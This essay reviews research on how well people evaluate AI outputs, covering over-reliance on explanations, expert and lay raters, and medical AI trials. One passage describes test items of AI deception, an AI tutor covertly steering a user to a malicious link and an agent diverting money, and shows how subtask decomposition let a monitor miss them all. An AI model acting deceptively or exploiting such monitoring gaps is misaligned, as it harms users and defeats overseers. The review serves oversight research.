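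In both groups, people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose when they read them and rose again after the research. The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct one. After the research, people moved towards GPT-4's answer more strongly when it was right, and on average the odds they gave to the correct option roughly doubled. But some of that gain would have appeared even if the research had only made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, because those answers were correct on three questions out of four.

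Unbiased research can raise a rater's confidence in a single wrong answer, because a search that finds no error justifies some extra confidence. Over many wrong answers, though, it should lower confidence on average, whereas in the experiment average confidence went up. Consider again the rater who starts at 75% and whose research exposes three in every ten wrong answers. Confidence rises to 81% on the seven that survive but falls to zero on the other three, so the average drops to 57%.

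Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Participants' notes fit this explanation, but the web itself may also have misled them. GPT-4 learned largely from online text, and it may have erred on questions where that text is misleading. If so, even an unbiased search would have found support for the wrong answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before searching. A comparison with a large group who searched before seeing its answer would help.

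These results may not hold in other settings. The raters were lay people, and experts might find evaluation easier and show less bias. The study tested two simple kinds of help, not multi-turn debate or other more competitive methods. Every question had two options, one of them correct, whereas a rater reviewing two hundred lines of code can reject one line and accept the rest. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and today's models are right more often, which gives raters less practice at catching errors.

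### Can people learn to discount a model's confidence?

There is some evidence that people can learn to adjust to an AI whose confidence is misleading. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when it was more likely to be wrong. In all three cases, the participants' accuracy and calibration steadily improved over repeated trials.

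Raters need to find out when a model was wrong to learn when to distrust it. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, but accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The questions covered many subjects, so one answer taught people little about the next. Raters whose work nobody else can check may never get even that much feedback. After a hundred approvals without a complaint, they may reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the model can be trusted.

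## Which kinds of AI explanation mislead raters, and which help?

Raters who never learn which of a model's answers were wrong have to spot the errors from what is on the screen. A language model usually follows its answer with an explanation (here, details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it). Many researchers hoped explanations would expose mistakes, because a rater who reads a bad argument can reject its conclusion.

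In many early experiments, though, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people accept more of its answers raised their scores. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that such gains might reflect only blind trust. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and explanations written by humans had the same effect. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

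In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a small fact-checking experiment with 16 people per condition, Si and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with language models. The model's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this effect but also made people reject more right answers. Passages retrieved from other texts did not cause over-reliance.

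### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two options, and saw an AI's answer to each. Participants did not know that half of the AI's answers were wrong. The AI's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The table shows the share of questions that people got right.

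| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, while sources helped in both cases. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers, whether or not the AI was right.

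Accuracy on the AI's errors was low in every row partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The main experiment had no unaided group, so it can compare the displays with each other but not with working without the AI.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. The links were also unusually good. They came from a separate search product, and the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong. A model that cited only pages supporting its own mistake would protect raters less.

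Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't, so they still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the contradiction was in front of them. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a flaw, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The other nine explanations were consistent, so a rater checking them for contradictions would have found none.

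### One fact-check shown in different ways

Jain and colleagues separated the parts of an explanation more thoroughly. Their 1,918 sentences came from real answers by Google's chatbot, and three trained fact-checkers voted on each one to supply the reference answer. The AI fact-checker, which was more accurate overall than individual raters, produced five kinds of output that the researchers could show or hide:

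- **Search results:** the queries it had typed into a search engine, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** a numbered list of the most relevant quotations from those pages, copied word for word.
- **Reasoning:** the separate factual claims in the sentence, each with a short argument that cited the quotations.
- **Verdicts:** a judgement of whether each claim, and the sentence as a whole, was accurate.
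- **Confidence:** a percentage, with a label of low, medium or high.

The researchers calculated the confidence figure by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often its usable runs agreed on the verdict. On the 280 sentences where this figure was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The AI's advice was therefore worst on the sentences where a developer would most want human judgement.

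Each participant was in one of ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different selections from the fact-checker's output, ranging from the search results alone to all five parts. The remaining group saw a simple debate between two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading.

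The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
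| Debate | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Raters corrected about six in ten of the AI's errors without help, but fewer than half when they saw the reasoning and verdicts. Adding a confidence score made little difference. Only the evidence display improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

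Raters also did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused a significant decline. This suggests that a verdict is most harmful when shown with something that supports it. However, at least one of the smaller declines was nearly significant, so the displays may differ less in their effects than these results suggest.

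Evidence can help raters even with a sentence that the AI got wrong. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, but its quotations could be sound even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Hiding the conclusion lets the rater use those quotations, though this would not help if the search had missed the relevant pages.

The finding that showing raters evidence helps them is less certain than the finding that showing them reasoning with verdicts hurts. Chance alone would produce an overall gain as large as the one from evidence about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays against no assistance, and across nine comparisons, at least one result like that would turn up nearly one time in five even if none of the displays worked. Chance would much less often produce a harm as large as the one from reasoning with verdicts.

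The best display also depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with evidence alone, showing reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by nearly 7 points on sentences the AI got right and lowered it by about 19 on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would give the better average only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues also observed that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, which fits this pattern. A developer who chose displays by average accuracy would therefore tend to adopt the more persuasive one as models improved, even though it leaves raters less able to correct the remaining errors.

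### Better raters needed less help

Jain and colleagues also tested a routing method that used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of human raters otherwise. With unaided raters, the method was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. With raters who saw the evidence, it was right on 91.3%. On the 280 sentences that went to raters, the AI would have been right on about 169, the unaided raters were right on about 200, and the raters who saw the evidence were right on about 237.

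Routing worked better here than in Shi and colleagues' study because the AI's confidence identified sentences that people judged better than the AI did. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. They also let people from the earlier rounds join the evidence experiment, so some of those raters had more practice than the unaided group they were compared with.

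A later round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with these unaided raters reached 90.3% accuracy, and showing them evidence raised that only to 90.5%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer significantly helped individual raters, and the full output of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

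The AI was still right on only 60.5% of those sentences. The raters had become much better than the AI, so following it was more likely to lead them into error, and its research could help them less. A display that helps beginners may therefore harm the same people a few months later. A developer who tests a display once and keeps using it would not notice this harm unless some raters continued to work without the display.

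### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that some displays help and others don't because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

A simple version can be written in symbols. Suppose a rater values each right answer at b, and the model is right a share a of the time. Checking costs the rater effort worth c, and exposes a share d of the model's errors, which the rater can then correct at no further cost. Checking is worthwhile when:

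c < (1 − a) × d × b

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents for each right answer and the model is right 80% of the time. Checking an answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort if checking exposes every error, but only 3 cents if it exposes three errors in ten. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking is worth only 2.5 cents even if it exposes every error. A useful explanation reduces the effort of checking or helps the rater catch more errors. As models improve, explanations have to become easier to check to keep raters checking as often as before.

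The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. In some conditions it also drew its route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, without subtracting the errors they would have made without the AI.

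In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but took more work to follow, and people accepted more wrong suggestions with them than with the drawing. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

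Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because every wrong explanation contains a visible error. Fok and Weld argue that, on other tasks, an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, whether or not it shows how the model reached it. They contrast two explanations that both highlight a piece of text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify an answer about his birthplace. A highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects isn't enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

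Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, people with AI beat both only three times, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence alone had been enough to produce the same result. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew how the experiments had turned out when they sorted them, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion. A fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

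The account fits much of what Jain and colleagues found. A quotation next to a claim saves the rater a search, and if no verdict is shown, deferring is harder because the rater has no ready-made answer to accept. Raters who saw only search results had to do most of the work themselves, and they took longer than with any other display without becoming more accurate. When verdicts were added, raters could again accept an answer without doing that work.

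Raters spent more time per sentence with every display than without help, including the displays that led to over-reliance, so they were not simply accepting the verdict to save time. Some may have read the reasoning carefully and found it convincing, or looked mainly for support for a verdict they had already seen, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

Money also had less effect than it did with mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. This may be because the bonus depended on a rater's overall score, so checking one more sentence might not have affected their pay. However, Recchia and colleagues paid extra for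 each correct answer, and their participants still became more confident in wrong answers.

A better explanation is that paying raters can make them try harder, but trying harder helps only if a check can expose the error. Anyone who follows a line through a maze can see it cross a wall, whereas a rater who spends longer on a persuasive argument about an unfamiliar subject may still miss the error. How much effort checking takes helps explain when people will try to check an answer, but whether they succeed depends on what the explanation reveals and what they already know.

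### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to try two other ways of making hard questions more manageable. They tested both on 122 items where the model had low confidence, including factual questions, questions about long stories, expert-level science questions and records of possibly deceptive AI behaviour.

In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. When three people voted on each item, the gain was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

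Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. Raters often followed bad advice, as the 61% figure shows, but the suggestions did not lower accuracy on the items the model got wrong. Unaided raters were right on only 19.3% of these items, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The suggestions seem to have helped most where raters could check them easily. On 16 questions about long stories, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 37.5% to 56.2%. A rater with a possible answer in mind can look for the relevant passage in the text. On 20 factual questions that required web searches, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 45% to 30%. To check a suggestion there, a rater had to redo much of the research, and it was tempting to accept the model's answer instead. Raters also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. These comparisons involve few items, so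 they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

In the other condition, GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks and answered them. People helped with the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. This worked best when an item consisted of separate facts. For example, if a question asks for a politician who took up a post in the year that two other events happened, a rater can look up each event and the model can combine the dates. On the factual questions, subtasks raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 55%, while the model alone scored 30%.

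Accuracy on the story questions also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed little to the gain. The model sent them almost none of those subtasks, and the final score was the same as the model's own. On 12 expert-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. Many of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some, the model answered every subtask confidently, sent none to people, and reached the wrong conclusion.

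With subtasks, the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception items, while unaided people had been right on nine by majority vote and the model alone on 14. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten subtasks about matters such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another item, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of them itself.

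A system that always answered "not suspicious" would have been right about the harmless conversations, which made up about a third of the deception items in the full dataset. A score of zero therefore suggests that the 17 items included no harmless ones, or that some final answers did not address the question.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the AI's behaviour, such as checking whether each step matches its stated goal. They also propose showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context that the subtasks removed. They have not yet tested either idea, and highlighting could lead raters to overlook deception the model didn't mark.

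## Does expertise protect evaluators from wrong AI advice?

Most of the raters in these experiments were lay people, who may have followed wrong advice because they knew too little to reject it. If so, developers could solve much of the problem by hiring experts. Medicine offers the best tests of this idea because biopsies and later check-ups establish the right answer for many cases, and researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many the doctors catch.

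### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

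| Readers | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions. According to the journal publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), these readers averaged more than 15 years of experience. If the rates in the table hold for the 40 test mammograms, they were right on about 71% overall, and the inexperienced readers on about 62%. Copying every AI suggestion would have given 70% accuracy.

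Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so 82.3% is not the experts' unaided score. The gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's health depended on the readings.

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service with and without AI, in an eye-tracking study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers assessed 60 cases alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.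 Their eyes also rested on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

But the readers did better with the tool on the 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% when working alone. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

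Both changes would also appear if the tool simply made readers flag fewer cases. That would spare healthy women some unnecessary tests but endanger the women whose cancers the tool missed.

Screening can improve overall despite a loss like this. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists become 32 percentage points less likely to find those cancers. That would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a gain of about four points on the other 90% of cancers would more than make up for it. The screening programme would be right to adopt the AI,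 even though its radiologists would be worse at catching the cancers the AI missed.

In one small study, false alarms from an AI swayed inexperienced readers but not the most experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed just 30 such readings, but the result makes sense, because an expert can look at the marked spot and recognise a normal variation, whereas there is no mark to check when the AI misses something.

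### Doctors who had learned about AI's mistakes

Medical experience may not prepare doctors for the ways language models fail. Qazi and colleagues therefore tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual medical references, but did not have to. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

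Physicians who received AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but the two groups' advice differed on only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per case for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

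Like the Dratsch experiment, the trial had no comparison group without AI advice. It shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had completed it, although *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) takes the training to have made no difference. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. Qazi's result has also prompted interest in other safeguards, such as the behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

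The doctors may have deferred to the AI as they would to a human expert. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Doctors routinely act on colleagues' opinions that they have no time to check, and they may treat a fluent model's advice the same way.

### What experts do with an explanation

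Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with doctors more directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In two experiments, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. The experiments tested four displays: the AI's prediction with its confidence, similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a plain-language explanation from a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

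The language model's explanations affected lay people most. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise lay people's average accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

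The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. The physicians were generalists, so this protection did not require specialist knowledge of skin disease.

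Physicians deferred more to the AI's answer when they saw it before making their own judgement, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. Experts who haven't yet settled on a diagnosis have none of their own to compare with the AI's answer, and may be open to the same confirmation bias as Recchia and colleagues' participants.

Seeing the AI's answer first can also help experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Experts who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may be harder to correct when they are wrong, even if they are also harder to mislead.

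Their own experiment tested which kinds of explanation help experts. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed a diagnosis instead of picking from a list. The first group had no help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice they showed.

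| Shown to radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

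Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses usually accepted the first one even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because the five look like a complete set. Online workers in Shi and colleagues' study had a similar problem with a list of candidate answers, and the radiologists' training did not protect the radiologists from it.

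Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped because doctors could better spot the model's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. They followed right diagnoses more often with the reasoning (91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%), and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

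Other analyses gave conflicting results on how much the format itself mattered. On cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, so reasoning had no clear advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. When the researchers instead adjusted statistically for GPT-4's mistakes, radiologists still scored highest with the reasoning.

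Still, the radiologists clearly did better with the reasoning than with no help, and so did specialists on cases from their own field, who gained about 13 points. When the AI was wrong, showing reasoning with its verdicts harmed Jain and colleagues' lay fact-checkers more than any other display. Expertise may explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Experts can also rely on a model too little, so a rater who resists its advice isn't necessarily exercising good judgement.

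### When specialists have little to gain

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 doctors on rare blood diseases at a Chinese hospital. Seven doctors came from each of four levels: recent graduates of residency training, senior doctors from other fields, blood specialists and consultant blood specialists. Each diagnosed five real patients from their admission records, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

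The list significantly improved the diagnoses of the two less specialised groups and brought them roughly level with the specialists. The specialists did not improve significantly, but they had started with high scores and had little room to improve. With only seven doctors in each group, the study could also easily have missed a small gain. Adding the reasoning made no significant difference to any group.

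Yu and colleagues also warn that the model could mislead doctors. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times higher, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 6 to nearly 5,900. The figure also combines doctors who were misled with doctors who simply got no useful help, since a doctor who had missed the diagnosis would rarely find it using a list that didn't contain it. The result shows that a bad list fails to help, but it doesn't measure how often such a list leads doctors to abandon a right answer.

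Doctors rated the AI's information as less useful when the list lacked the right diagnosis. But they gave these ratings after the researchers had revealed the answer, so the ratings aren't evidence that anyone noticed the problem in time.

### Cardiologists who caught the model's inventions

The most encouraging trial with experts is *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, by O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Google. Nine general cardiologists reviewed the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited disease of the heart muscle. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and one, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That cardiologist could read AMIE's full assessment and ask it questions in a chat window. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing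 which had been made with AMIE's help.

The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the 107 assisted assessments and 24.3% of the 107 unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported that AMIE had produced a hallucination (an invented or unsupported statement) that was probably clinically significant. In one, AMIE described an abnormality in the heart wall that appeared nowhere in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, two scans gave different figures for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE, which did not have the dates, concluded that one must be wrong. The patient's chart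 showed that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the scans.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations. But only the cardiologists themselves counted them, so the count excludes any they missed. Ashoo describes a study published in September 2026 that avoided this problem by testing whether junior clinicians caught hallucinations that the researchers already knew about in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians caught 15.8% of them, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. These were junior doctors in simulated consultations, so experienced cardiologists might well do better, but the trial with AMIE doesn't measure by how much.

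The fall in errors is stronger evidence because the specialists who identified the errors did not know which assessments had used AI. AMIE may have caused some of the 14 remaining errors, but it prevented more errors than it caused.

Several features of the trial probably explain why help worked so well. Nobody planted errors, so the advice was wrong less often than in the experiments by Dratsch and Qazi. The cardiologists also had evidence that AMIE lacked, including the original scans and heart tracings, and could often check a claim just by looking at a report. A cardiologist who doubted a statement could ask about it and keep the rest of the assessment, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggested BI-RADS category has to accept or reject it entirely. Much of AMIE's benefit came from reminding cardiologists of things they had left out, and an expert can often see at once that such a reminder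 is relevant. However, specialists found wrong diagnoses about as often with AMIE as without it.

The trial was limited because everyone worked at one American centre, the cardiologists never met the patients, and the main measure was specialists' opinions rather than patients' health. The cardiologists also knew when they had AMIE's help, which may have influenced their own reports. They said the help had increased their confidence in 52.3% of cases, but no one tested whether the extra confidence was justified.

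### Judgements that experts could make alone

Experts may also lose this protection if they stop practising without AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI detection, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. If the finding holds up, using AI every day could weaken the skill that lets experts catch its errors.

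Researchers could measure these losses only because someone knew the right answer and experts could often reach it unaided. Without the AI tool, the mammogram readers had found a median of 71% of the cancers that it later failed to mark. They therefore had the knowledge to find many of these cancers, but with the tool they missed some that they could find alone.

None of these studies directly measures how experts respond to an AI output that no expert could judge. Experts would have less accuracy to lose there, since their unaided judgement would already be poor, but they would also lose the protections that worked in these trials. The cardiologists caught details that AMIE had invented by looking at the patient's records, and the primary care physicians could compare an explanation with what they knew about skin disease. An expert who has neither the evidence nor the knowledge to test an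 explanation may respond to it much as the lay people did, though this is an inference from these results.

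## When can even an expert with AI help not verify an output?

The cardiologists could test AMIE's claims because they had the patients' records. How often experts will meet an output they can't test, even with AI help, depends partly on whether checking work is easier than doing it, which has long been disputed.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for many problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Research is harder to judge, but Leike notes that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI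 conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they still agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That rate of agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 23% of papers. Committees that accepted 23% at random would agree 65% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The committees therefore agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance, and they could both be wrong even when they agreed.

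AI help is meant to make checking easier. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagined a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs, but they could easily confirm one if a second model named the faulty line and an input that triggers it.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks that people who delegate work often don't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be, in ways he would have paid to fix. He didn't notice the flaws when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to remove the flaws. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold the neck at a bad angle, which the user adjusts to without thinking and which causes pain only much later.

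A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. A refrigerator may have flaws that its owner never spots, but building a better one would still be far harder than spotting them. Wentworth replied that for AI safety, a single property that people can't verify is enough to block delegation if their survival depends on it.

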